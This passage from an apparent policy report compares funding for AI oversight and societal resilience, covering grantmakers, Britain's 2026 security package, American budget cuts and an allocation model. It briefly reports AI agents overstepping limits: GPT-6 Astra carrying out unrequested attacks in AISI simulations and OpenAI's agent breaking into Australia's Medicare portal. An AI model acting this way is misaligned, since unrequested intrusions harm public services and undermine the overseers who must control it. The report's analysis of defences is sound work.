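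Some other funders have tried to avoid the conflict. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but Manifund reports that Coefficient now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its policy grants independent of the companies' fortunes. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

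Ties to AI companies are still common among the established funders. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. They may since have sold or given away their shares, and investing in a company does not prove that a funder favours it when making grants. But a donor looking for independent money would find that many of the field's largest funders have had a stake in an AI developer.

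A mix of funders with different interests is probably the best protection for groups, because they can then survive losing one grant. It is therefore important that other donors do not leave biosecurity because the OpenAI Foundation has arrived. So far they have not, since Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew faster than planned in the same year. If they did leave, the OpenAI Foundation's grants would add little to total funding, and people tied to an AI company would have much more say over how society defends itself against AI.

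### Money moved, or money added

The table brings the main figures together. Amounts at different stages should not be added up, and the OpenAI Foundation's rows overlap.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Category | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security, field-building | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $30 million | Biosecurity | Committed |
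| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security, field-building | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $65 million | Biosecurity | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security, field-building | Expected for the full year |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, to early September | over $150 million | Biosecurity | Committed |
| SFF | 2025 | $34.3 million | About 86% AI, 7% biosecurity | Recommended |
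| SFF | 2026 main round | $63.1 million | No split by cause | Recommended |
| Longview | 2025 | over $60 million | AI safety | Directed, mostly through other donors |
| Longview | 2026 | $200 million | AI safety | Target, no longer on its website |
| Astralis | 2026 | about $100 million | AI safety and governance | Planned |
| Hewlett | Five years from 2026 | $100 million | Infrastructure defence, technology risks, governance | Pledged |
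| OpenAI Foundation | From October 2025, no end date | $25 billion | Disease research and AI resilience | Pledged |
| OpenAI Foundation | June 2026 | over $130 million | Biology, cyber, model safety, young people | Being finalised |
| OpenAI Foundation | Eight months to early December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes | Approved |
| OpenAI Foundation | By early December 2026 | several hundred million dollars | All programmes | Paid |

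A rough calculation shows how much depends on the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished list. The AI safety funders in Manifund's table gave about $570 million in 2025. Adding Coefficient's biosecurity grants brings the total to about $630 million, about 11% of which went to biosecurity, including SFF's small contribution.

For 2026, Manifund's estimates add up to about $1.85 billion, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Adding Coefficient's biosecurity grants, at their pace up to September, and one year of Hewlett's initiative brings the total to about $2.09 billion. Resilience would receive about 10% of that if none of the Hewlett and OpenAI Foundation money went to biological or cyber defence, and about 23% if all of it did. Its share could therefore have stayed flat or doubled.

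These percentages are uncertain for other reasons too. Manifund's table counts some grants twice, because funders give to one another, and many of its figures are estimates. The calculation also leaves out specialist biosecurity funders such as Sentinel Bio, and any cyber defence funding that Coefficient counts under AI security. Carefully classifying individual grants would give better estimates. Researchers could use Manifund's database of more than 4,900 grants, although it cannot include recipients that funders have not disclosed.

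Spending data suggests that funders have added money for resilience rather than taken it from oversight. Coefficient's AI and biosecurity budgets both more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, and both grew again in 2026. Coefficient is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which makes it unlikely that it is funding one cause by cutting another. The OpenAI Foundation and Hewlett brought new money, while Tallinn and Astralis are putting more into forms of oversight. None of these funders has announced a cut in oversight funding to pay for resilience.

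The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for AI safety research and governance, did shrink, but for other reasons. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. Its departing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. A successor fund has taken over part of its role. Coefficient publishes no total for its governance funding, so it could still have moved money out of governance without outsiders noticing.

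Even as budgets grow, causes still compete for the time of the people who choose and manage grants. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much good it can do. An experienced grantmaker who spends a month on an alignment project cannot spend that month looking for someone to secure benchtop DNA synthesizers. The OpenAI Foundation is even more short-staffed. In November 2026, it had publicly named only three people on its resilience team, including the biology lead, and had no way for AI safety groups to apply for money. Hiring people who can find good projects in biology and cyber defence could therefore do more to change where the money goes than another large pledge.

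## How governments have moved: Britain's package of October 2026 and American spending

Governments can spend far more on resilience than philanthropists can, and they run many of the services that a disaster would strain. Britain and the United States have moved in opposite directions since 2024. Britain added money for biological and cyber defence in October 2026. The American government endorsed the same kinds of defence while cutting, or trying to cut, many of the programmes that provide them.

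### What Britain announced

In November 2024 Britain set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research with about £8 million (TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*). It announced much larger sums in 2026. In January the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AISI, announced more than £210 million to protect the government's own systems (DSIT's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*). In May it promised £90 million for cyber resilience across the economy (DSIT's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences*).

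The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the October package four days before his Budget. The table lists the package's main security items, from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Item | Amount | Purpose | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments | Announced |
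| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Stronger monitoring, and countermeasures for priority pathogens | Announced |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents that help defend British networks | First phase funded |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | Announced |
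| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing models, research and technical standards | Already operating |

The first four items are defensive and total £295 million, about two and a half times the increase for AISI. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the whole package at over £700 million. The rest went mostly to British AI companies, chip design and wider use of AI.

The £295 million is a rough measure of defensive spending. It includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies, which leaves £35 million for the rest of the Cyber Shield. It excludes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Adding the unit would bring the defensive total to £335 million. The Budget also listed £154 million for strengthening cyber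 defences. That may include the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre, so adding it to the total could count that money twice.

The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, had already given AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If the new money covers the same period, AISI's budget rises by half, to £360 million. The government had also already funded resilience. Besides its cyber plans, it committed £1 billion in 2025 to a network of national biosecurity centres, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Britain has therefore expanded both oversight and resilience, as philanthropists have, though the new money favours resilience.

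### How long the money lasts, and how much is new

HM Treasury gives no period for any of the five sums in the table, although it does for some smaller ones, such as £23 million over three years for research on AI's economic effects. DSIT's budget for day-to-day costs is set until March 2029 and its budget for long-term investment until March 2030, according to its budget memorandum to Parliament (DSIT, 2026). If spending starts in April 2027 and stops at one of those dates, the £295 million will come to about £148 million a year over two years or £98 million a year over three. AISI's increase would be £60 million or £40 million a year.

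Most of the money is probably new. techUK, which represents technology companies, says the Budget provides new money for AI security and cyber defence but repackages existing money for quantum technology. DSIT reported in May that it had received nothing extra from the Treasury since the Spending Review, so the October sums do not simply repeat an earlier increase. The NCSC had already announced the Cyber Shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026).

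The announced spending may not all be new money. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) promises that every policy is "fully funded over the forecast", but a government can fund a policy by cutting something else in the same department. The next budgets that departments submit to Parliament should show whether their totals have risen as much as the announcements imply.

### What has started

British officials already use AI to look for software flaws. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government had found 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in important parts of the public sector (Paul, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*). That same week, 32 government services still went offline while staff dealt with the PHP flaws.

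The NERV Centre will achieve little if its warnings go to organisations that, like many small water utilities, have nobody to act on them. £10 million a year would pay for about 90 people to help with repairs, at the $150,000 (about £112,000) salary assumed earlier for a shared security specialist. The Budget describes the centre's job as reducing the country's exposure as well as understanding it, which would allow such work.

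The Cyber Shield is at an earlier stage. Officials are still scoping a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try a product under supervision before the usual rules apply in full. James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, told Professional Security that nobody yet knows when the tools will be ready or how far they will act without human oversight. He also said that staff need training, which his company sells. Oversight is important because an agent that closes the wrong connection at a hospital could do as much harm as an intruder.

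The AI Biosecurity Lab is also new. The government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will work with the national health, animal health and defence laboratories. The lab will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The government has yet to give details of the lab's scientific advisory committee.

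The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures may be useful sooner, because it can strengthen existing services, and it could also help against natural disease. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) notes cases of Marburg virus, Ebola and Andes virus around the world over the past year. HM Treasury has not said how it will divide the money between surveillance and countermeasures.

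### Credits are not cash

Only £100 million of the £300 million in Paul's headline about the lab is public money. The other £200 million is an upper limit on in-kind contributions from two AI companies. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute expertise and research tools.

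The lab cannot use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. Suppose it spent its whole £100 million over three years on staff who cost £100,000 a year each. It could employ about 330 people, and each would have to use about £200,000 worth of AI models a year to exhaust the credits. The lab will also need equipment and supplies, so it will have fewer staff and even more credits for each. Agents that run day and night could use many credits, and some projects may justify this. The lab's managers will still be tempted to choose projects that need a lot of AI and little laboratory work, because the AI is free to them. But testing and manufacturing are often the slow and expensive steps in producing a vaccine.

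Relying on the two companies could also cause problems later. If the lab builds an outbreak-detection system around one company's model, it will have to pay that company's prices when the credits run out, or rebuild the system. The company could retire the model or restrict access. The model may refuse some tasks, as commercial models did when Hugging Face asked for help analysing the July attack. The lab's agreements provide for trusted access to powerful models, which should reduce such refusals, but the lab would still be wise to keep a tested alternative that no supplier can switch off.

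Having two main suppliers helps because the lab can compare them and move work between them. The lab could also require its most important tools to run on more than one company's models. Vaccines and laboratory tests are less of a problem, since they will work regardless of which model helped design them.

A harder problem is that the British government also tests these companies' models and may want to regulate them. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations, and it needs to be free to publish the next such finding. The AI Biosecurity Lab's independence from AISI gives some protection, because losing the credits would not affect AISI's testing budget. Ministers could still hesitate to upset a company that supports one of their best-known projects. People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's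 behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). His past role is a good reason to publish the deal's terms, though it is no evidence that he influenced them. The most useful details would be when the credits expire, what the lab will pay afterwards and whether a company can object to publication.

### American language and American budgets

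American policy documents have favoured resilience. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a national resilience strategy and gave states and local governments more responsibility for disaster preparedness. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for stronger cyber defence of critical infrastructure, investment in biosecurity and better preparation for AI incidents. It also gave CAISI a leading role in testing frontier models for national security risks.

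The budgets show a different pattern. Each American financial year begins in October of the previous calendar year, and a president's budget request takes effect only if Congress approves it.

| Programme | Earlier level | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | About $2.9 billion in 2025 | White House requested a $491 million cut for 2026 |
| State and local cyber grants | $400 million in 2023 | $300 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025, the last year funded by the 2021 law that created them |
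| Genomic surveillance of disease | About $360 million a year, 2020–2025 | About $155 million in 2026, and $70 million requested for 2027 |
| Medical countermeasures | About $2.8 billion in 2025 for development, purchases and the national stockpile | Health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025 |

The White House said the $491 million cut to CISA would end work on disinformation and remove duplication with state programmes, although the disinformation work was far too small to account for most of the cut. Members of the House committee that writes spending bills proposed cutting about $135 million instead, so the request is a poor guide to what Congress would accept. But CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025, and restoring the money later would not by itself bring back the experienced advisers who helped water utilities.

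The state and local grants declined on a schedule that Congress had set in 2021. When the programme's legal authority lapsed in September 2025, Congress briefly extended it, but the extension did not provide new money. Federal support for MS-ISAC ended the same month, and the centre turned to membership fees, which the smallest utilities are least able to pay. Less than a year later, OpenAI chose MS-ISAC for its Daybreak pilot. Model access may help the centre's members, but it is a different kind of support from federal funding that paid for staff.

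The vaccine projects used mRNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making part of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers can redesign such a vaccine quickly once they know a new virus's genetic sequence. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections. They do prevent many severe illnesses and deaths, and that protection would matter most in a lethal pandemic. The department had earlier announced $500 million for vaccines based on whole inactivated viruses, an older method that generally takes longer to adapt. America still spends heavily on countermeasures, but it has moved away from one of the best options for a new pathogen.

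CAISI has never had much money. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. AISI's £240 million, spread over three or four years, comes to £60 million to £80 million a year, roughly eight to eleven times the American sum. The American government has not cut resilience funding to pay for more oversight.

Federal support for resilience has therefore fallen in several important areas, even while officials said they favoured it. The new policy on DNA screening is an exception, and it costs the government little because suppliers do most of the work. Federal spending was also high before the cuts. At the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, Britain's £295 million is worth about $395 million. The White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by more than that in a single year, which would still have left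 CISA with about $2.4 billion.

### Australia

Australia's 2026–27 budget, published the month before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, gave Services Australia A$160.4 million over four years to improve its cyber security. The Department of Home Affairs got A$89.3 million to continue and improve its cyber programmes, according to iTnews' *Gov to sustain key tech programs with new billions* (2026).

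The Services Australia programme averages about A$40 million a year, many times what it would have cost to monitor the agency's tip-off mailbox. A large cyber budget does not guarantee that someone will notice such a gap. Budgets labelled "cyber security" also omit some security spending. For example, Australia's A$654.3 million for its digital identity system includes extra security controls, but the published total does not separate their cost.

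### What public and private money can each carry

Philanthropic funding comes closest to government funding in AI safety research and model testing. AISI's extra £120 million is about $160 million, the same as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. A philanthropist could easily match CAISI's $10 million too, but giving the money to an independent testing group would be simpler than giving it to a federal agency, and would keep some expertise outside a government that might change its priorities. The group would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

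Coefficient's biosecurity grants could reach about $217 million in 2026, almost as much as Britain's £165 million (about $221 million) biosecurity initiative, which will probably be spread over several years. One large foundation can therefore make a noticeable difference to new British biosecurity work, but it could not do the same in the United States. Replacing the $205 million a year that federal genomic surveillance has lost would use nearly all of Coefficient's biosecurity budget, and the $2.8 billion for countermeasures was about 13 times that budget.

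Cyber defence is harder for either to cover. Britain's £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre is less than 1% of the £14.7 billion that the country's cyber security companies earn in a year. Government money makes the most difference where it reaches organisations that buy little from those companies, or where it comes with rules. A foundation can pay for a hospital's backup system but has no power to make every hospital test one. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could require essential services to improve their defences. Ministers are also asking other large companies to sign a voluntary pledge to make security a board responsibility and demand basic standards from suppliers.

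Governments are better placed than philanthropists to pay for services that must continue for decades, such as disease surveillance, vaccine stockpiles and emergency teams, but the American cuts show that this funding can disappear quickly. Philanthropists can fund a small team through a gap or pay to test whether a programme works. If they promise to replace every cut, though, a government has less reason to restore the money.

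The same problem could arise at the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government also wants philanthropists to support. A donation of £20 million would add nothing if the Treasury then cut its contribution by the same amount. Donors could make their grants conditional on the government spending its full £100 million, and direct the money to laboratory work that the companies' credits cannot buy.

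## Comparing the cases: where the next dollar does most

Donors cannot yet rank the five defences and oversight by how much harm another dollar would avert. Each existing estimate, such as Britain's estimate of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent on DNA screening, covers only one measure and depends on guesses about rare disasters. The table instead compares features that affect the ranking. Its grades of high, medium and low are rough judgements based on the earlier cases.

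| Area | Threat covered | Time to deploy | Evidence of effect | Who else will pay | Benefit without AI risk | Value if capability stays concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Pathogens built from ordered DNA | A year for US grantees, three or more for most companies | Rarely blocks honest buyers; little public evidence on attackers | DNA companies, once the law requires it | Medium | Medium |
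| Pathogen detection | Contagious outbreaks of any origin | Running now; a year for a large expansion | Good for known viruses, weak for new ones | Governments, though US funding is falling | High | Medium |
| Fixing software flaws | Break-ins through shared software | Weeks to months for a patch, years for old systems | Strong for finding flaws, weak for getting patches installed | Large companies, but rarely for old versions | High | Medium |
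| Water, power and hospitals | Disruption of local services | Days for one site, years for all | Manual operation worked in real attacks | Governments and customers | High | Medium |
| Incident response | Break-ins by criminals or AI agents | Months | Two well-documented cases, few trials | Developers and national cyber agencies | Medium | High |
| Frontier-lab oversight | Misuse and loss of control of the newest models | Running now; new tests take months | Finds real dangers; short delays so far | Governments and developers | Low | High |

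### How the areas differ

Time to deploy depends mostly on how many people have to act. A technician can take one water controller off the internet in an afternoon, but doing the same at 40,000 small utilities takes years. Even binding rules leave gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, points out that the new American policy on DNA screening covers only newly made benchtop synthesizers. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old machines but do not have to.

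Cyber defences have better evidence behind them, but biological defences protect against larger losses. A $7,500 share of a security specialist breaks even for a small water utility if a serious attack would cost the town $500,000 and the specialist cuts the yearly chance of one by 1.5 percentage points. Funding the 2027 plans for Commec and its list of dangerous sequences would cost $883,300. If an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, that spending breaks even if it has about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing one. A donor could test the estimate for the specialist within a few years, but nobody can test the one for the pandemic. A donor who insists on measurable results will therefore choose the water utility, even though the DNA tools might do far more good.

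Gronvall calls screening only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. This is a reasonable view of where the next dollar should go, because DNA companies will have to pay for much of the screening anyway, and vaccines and hospitals also protect people from natural disease.

In incident response, a desk that takes warnings from developers is most useful while a few companies run all the dangerous systems, but monitoring at hospitals becomes more useful as more people can run those systems.

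### An illustrative budget

A simple model shows how a funder might divide a budget under uncertainty. It assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of spending in an area adds the same benefit. If a funder spends *x*ₒ on oversight and *x*ᵣ on resilience, the total benefit is

*w*ₒ ln *x*ₒ + *w*ᵣ ln *x*ᵣ

where the weights *w*ₒ and *w*ᵣ measure how much a doubling is worth in each area. The marginal return in an area is *w*/*x*. The best budget makes the two marginal returns equal, so each area's share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. When the weights are uncertain, the funder uses their expected values.

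The weights here are invented. Oversight gets 6 if dangerous capabilities stay concentrated in a few companies and 2 if they diffuse. Resilience gets 2 if they stay concentrated and 4 if they diffuse. With a probability *p* of diffusion, the expected weights are 6 − 4*p* for oversight and 2 + 2*p* for resilience, and resilience's share of the budget is

(2 + 2*p*) / (8 − 2*p*)

Resilience gets about 32% of the budget if the chance of diffusion is 20%, and about 56% if it is 80%. Resilience and oversight get equal shares when the chance is two-thirds, and oversight still gets a third of the budget if diffusion is certain.

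The next table changes the weights.

| Assumption | Resilience share at 20% chance of diffusion | At 50% | At 80% | Shares equal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 32% | 43% | 56% | 67% |
| Oversight keeps more value after diffusion (4, not 2) | 30% | 38% | 45% | 100% |
| Resilience is worth more after diffusion (8, not 4) | 38% | 56% | 71% | 40% |
| Resilience is worth the same either way (4 and 4) | 43% | 50% | 59% | 50% |
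| Donor worries mostly about loss of control (oversight 12 and 6, resilience 1 and 2) | 10% | 14% | 20% | never |

Two donors who agree that diffusion has an 80% chance could therefore give resilience anything from 20% to 71%. Their beliefs about the threat matter at least as much as their beliefs about diffusion. The short lag of open-weight models suggests a high value of *p* for cyber skills, but there is no comparable measurement for biology, so a funder may want to calculate the two separately.

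The value of the next dollar also depends on how returns change as spending grows. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation in fields with many different problems, because people solve the cheapest ones first. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly constant while research spending has grown exponentially. He expects the rule to fail in very new fields, where returns may be higher, and in very mature ones, where they may be lower. Securing benchtop synthesizers is a very new field, so its returns may be higher. Helping water utilities may not follow the rule either, because the thousandth utility costs about as much to help as the first, at least until specialists run short.

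*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, used logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking but assumed that returns fall more slowly for the charity evaluator GiveWell, with the marginal return proportional to *x*^−0.375 instead of *x*^−1. If marginal returns are *w* × *x*^−*η*, the budget shares are proportional to *w*^(1/*η*). With *η* = 0.375 and the original weights, resilience gets only 11% of the budget at a 20% chance of diffusion, but 66% at 80%. *concave and convex altruism*, another post on the forum, explains the rule that produces such results: fund the best option at the margin until another overtakes it. When returns fall slowly, the first option can absorb much more money before it is overtaken.

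### Time that only prepared defenders can use

The model adds up the benefits of oversight and resilience as if they were independent, but the extra time from oversight helps only defenders who use it. If a programme protects *r* organisations a month and the adaptation buffer lasts *b* months, it protects *r* × *b* organisations before the capability spreads. Each extra month protects another *r* organisations, or none if there is no programme.

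The table applies this to security specialists shared by small water utilities, using the cost assumed earlier and spreading the work evenly over the year.

| Yearly budget | Utilities helped each month | Helped in a six-month buffer | Gain from one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million | about 110 | about 650 | about 110 |
| $300 million | about 3,300 | about 20,000 | about 3,300 |

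Delaying a dangerous capability by a month is therefore worth about 30 times as much with the national programme as with the small one. A donor who funds only oversight or only resilience should want someone else to fund the other.

This doesn't mean the two should get equal money, because open-weight models lag behind and so provide some time for free. Suppose a funder has $100 million, the buffer is already six months, and each $10 million spent on oversight adds a month. The funder protects the most organisations by spending $80 million on resilience and $20 million on oversight. If a month cost $5 million, oversight would get $35 million, and if a month cost more than about $17 million, it would get nothing. Nobody knows what a month would actually cost, and OpenAI, not a donor, decided how long to delay Astra. The calculation also leaves out oversight's other benefits, such as controls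 on systems inside the labs.

Some projects serve both frontier-lab governance and societal resilience. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, proposes a "frontier capabilities observatory". The observatory would spend heavily on computing to test, under controlled conditions, how far the strongest models can go on dangerous tasks. Defenders would then learn sooner what to prepare for.

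Resilience measures can also depend on one another. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) rates 13 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as cutting off a model's computing power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 work together only 28% of the time. Making one perfect raises that to 31%, while raising all 12 to 95% gives 54%. Logarithmic returns describe such a case poorly, because the first few grants achieve almost nothing without the rest. A donor with a small budget should either find partners to fund the full set or choose a problem where partial progress helps, as it does with water utilities.

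### When to start

Suppose a defence takes three years of steady work to put in place, and the buffer lasts six months. If work begins when the warning comes, only a sixth of it will be done when the capability spreads. To finish in time, defenders would have to begin 30 months before the warning. If they waited for the warning, an oversight programme that doubled the buffer to a year would still leave two-thirds of the work undone.

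Funders should therefore start slow measures now, without waiting for an alarming test result. These include laws on DNA screening, trained staff for small utilities, and replacements for old hospital systems. Work that depends on a threat's details, such as patching a newly found flaw, has to wait, but funders can make sure in advance that the maintainers are in place and know whom to call.

The date of the warning is also uncertain, which favours early work in another way. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that if a danger comes soon, fewer people will have worked on it, so each contribution matters more. Suppose a capability has a 30% chance of spreading in one year and a 70% chance of spreading in five, and donors spend $100 million a year on preparing for it. They will have spent only $100 million by the time it spreads in the first case,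 compared with $500 million in the second. With logarithmic returns, a dollar that helps only in the early case is worth 0.3/100, and one that helps only in the late case is worth 0.7/500. The dollar for the early case does about twice as much good, even though that case is less likely.

Only quick measures can help in the early case, so a funder should pay for some of them too, such as offline backups and removing controllers from the internet. Cotton-Barratt's own results also show how much such reasoning depends on its assumptions. His paper compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in the following 50. With his colleagues' median estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable. When he assumed instead that today's work attracts more people later, work on the later case was about 50% more valuable. A funder faces the same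 trade-off when choosing between buying respirators and training biosecurity specialists, who may go on to train others.

### Neglected areas and displaced money

If returns are logarithmic, an area with half as much money as another of equal weight has twice the marginal return. Resilience's share of philanthropic spending in 2026 is roughly 10% to 23%, well below the 32% that the model gives it even at a low chance of diffusion. But much of the remaining money pays for alignment research rather than oversight, so although the comparison may show that resilience is neglected, it doesn't show that oversight has too much money.

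Parts of oversight are also neglected. Watney estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to carry out its part of the US AI Action Plan, more than eight times what Congress set aside for its predecessor in 2024. Watney blames inertia and low political interest for the gap, and thinks skilled advocates could close it. A successful $2 million campaign could bring in more public money for testing in one year than most donors could give.

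A neglected area is a good choice only if other funders don't cut their giving when a new donor arrives. Economists call such cuts crowding out. If a donor gives $1 million and others give $600,000 less, the area gains $400,000. The loss is smaller if the others spend their $600,000 on something nearly as good. For example, if the OpenAI Foundation paid for a biosecurity project that Coefficient had planned to fund, Coefficient could fund another one instead.

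Support from powerful organisations can make an area less neglected even if they spend little. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter urging Congress to make DNA screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Many DNA companies want a law too because, as Gammack explains, those that screen may lose orders to those that don't. Another campaign group might therefore add little. But Congress has not yet acted, so help with drafting or evidence that answers a hesitant senator's questions could still be useful.

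Besides attaching conditions to grants, donors can reduce crowding out by paying only for results. Bengio and colleagues mention advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product if someone develops it. This could work for a cheap, comfortable respirator or a secure replacement for old water controllers. The funder would pay nothing for failed designs, and companies would compete to supply the successful one. But a commitment doesn't help a small team that needs to pay salaries before it has a product.

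### People, supplies and redirected grants

A funder can also run out of good ways to spend. Watney expects people, not money, to be the main limit on AI policy work, and Coefficient Giving says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. In a field as small as DNA synthesis security, ten times as much money next year would mostly raise salaries or pay for weaker projects.

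Other areas could use more money immediately. SecureBio's laboratory has spare capacity because sequencing supplies are expensive, and respirator manufacturers can fill large orders without waiting for more biosecurity experts. A large resilience budget should therefore start with supplies and equipment while also funding training for the remaining work. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. A multi-year grant lets them hire permanent staff straight away, even if they spend little in the first year.

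Redirecting a grant is a harder decision than adding one, because the old recipient loses the money. Suppose a field spends $80 million on oversight and $20 million on resilience. With the original weights and a 20% chance of diffusion, the next dollar does 1.85 times as much good in resilience as in oversight. Moving a dollar from oversight to resilience therefore does only 46% as much good as adding a new dollar to resilience. At an 80% chance of diffusion, moving a dollar does 81% as much good as adding one. To reach the ideal split at a 20% chance, the field could move about $12 million from oversight to resilience or add about $17 million to resilience.

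These figures leave out the skills that could be wasted by moving the money. A team that loses its grant may break up, and someone who has spent years learning to design tests for AI models can't easily become a water engineer. A funder can avoid most of this loss by giving new money to resilience and deciding on each oversight grant when it comes up for renewal. Redirecting a grant makes more sense when the project has failed or another funder is ready to take over its support.

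### Measuring resilience

Without measurements, a funder can't tell whether a shift in funding has worked. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* offers three groups of indicators for comparing countries or tracking one over time. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as crowded hospitals or heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and quick software patching. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as DNA screening rules and training for security staff.

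A trial of the framework on Australia used published data. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 30.5% of its businesses with at least ten employees had suffered cyber incidents, against an average of 19.5%. It did not require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale. A funder could use such results to find gaps, but some are ambiguous. For example, a high rate of reported incidents could mean weak defences or good detection.

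The trial also shows that a ranking can mislead funders. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but in 2024 only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices. Two years later, the government failed to notice OpenAI's agent in its Medicare portal. The 15% figure would have been a better guide than the ranking.

The framework also sets no standard for how much resilience is enough, so it could not be used to judge whether Australia was well prepared, and it does not combine the indicators into a single score. Its developers could not find a cybersecurity index with useful detail, and much of the data was old. They left out loss of control because nobody had defined the relevant capacities well enough. They chose the indicators as examples, without evidence that improving each one would reduce harm from AI. For example, a country could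 train more security staff and raise its score on that indicator while its water utilities still had nobody to call for help.

Mengesha and colleagues instead test what a government can do against many scenarios, without estimating how likely each one is. Their example is Britain, which put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 and was then unprepared for a virus that spread without symptoms. In their pilot, bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked first under most of the rules they tried. This suggests some cheap early steps, such as deciding which agency would lead in each kind of crisis. But the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. The method also ranks priorities without showing how much to spend on each.

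For a single grant, a direct test is better than either framework. Joshua and colleagues want 90% of DNA suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic trial attacks by 2030. They also want legitimate customers to have cheap and easy access. This second target stops suppliers from meeting the first by refusing every difficult order. Other defences need similar pairs of targets. A water utility, for example, could measure how quickly it switches to manual operation and whether the water stays safe during the switch.

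### The case for a large shift

A large shift would give resilience at least half of the combined budget for oversight and resilience. It makes most sense for a donor who worries mainly about misuse and expects dangerous capabilities to spread within months. Such a donor can argue that developers should pay for most of their own testing, that governments have the legal powers oversight needs, and that OpenAI's warning delayed Astra by at most 27 days. Also, most defences will be useful even if the forecast is wrong.

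The argument is strongest for cyber defences that poor organisations can install quickly. It is weaker for biology, where attackers may keep their advantage. A donor would also have to show that the money could reach competent people, and that governments would not cut their own budgets in response.

### The case for a modest shift

A donor who is unsure about both diffusion and loss of control has good reason to hedge. Putting most new money into resilience for a few years while keeping oversight funding at its current level would start work on defences that take a long time to build, without breaking up experienced oversight teams. It would also make each month gained by oversight more valuable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports combining the two, calling resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult.

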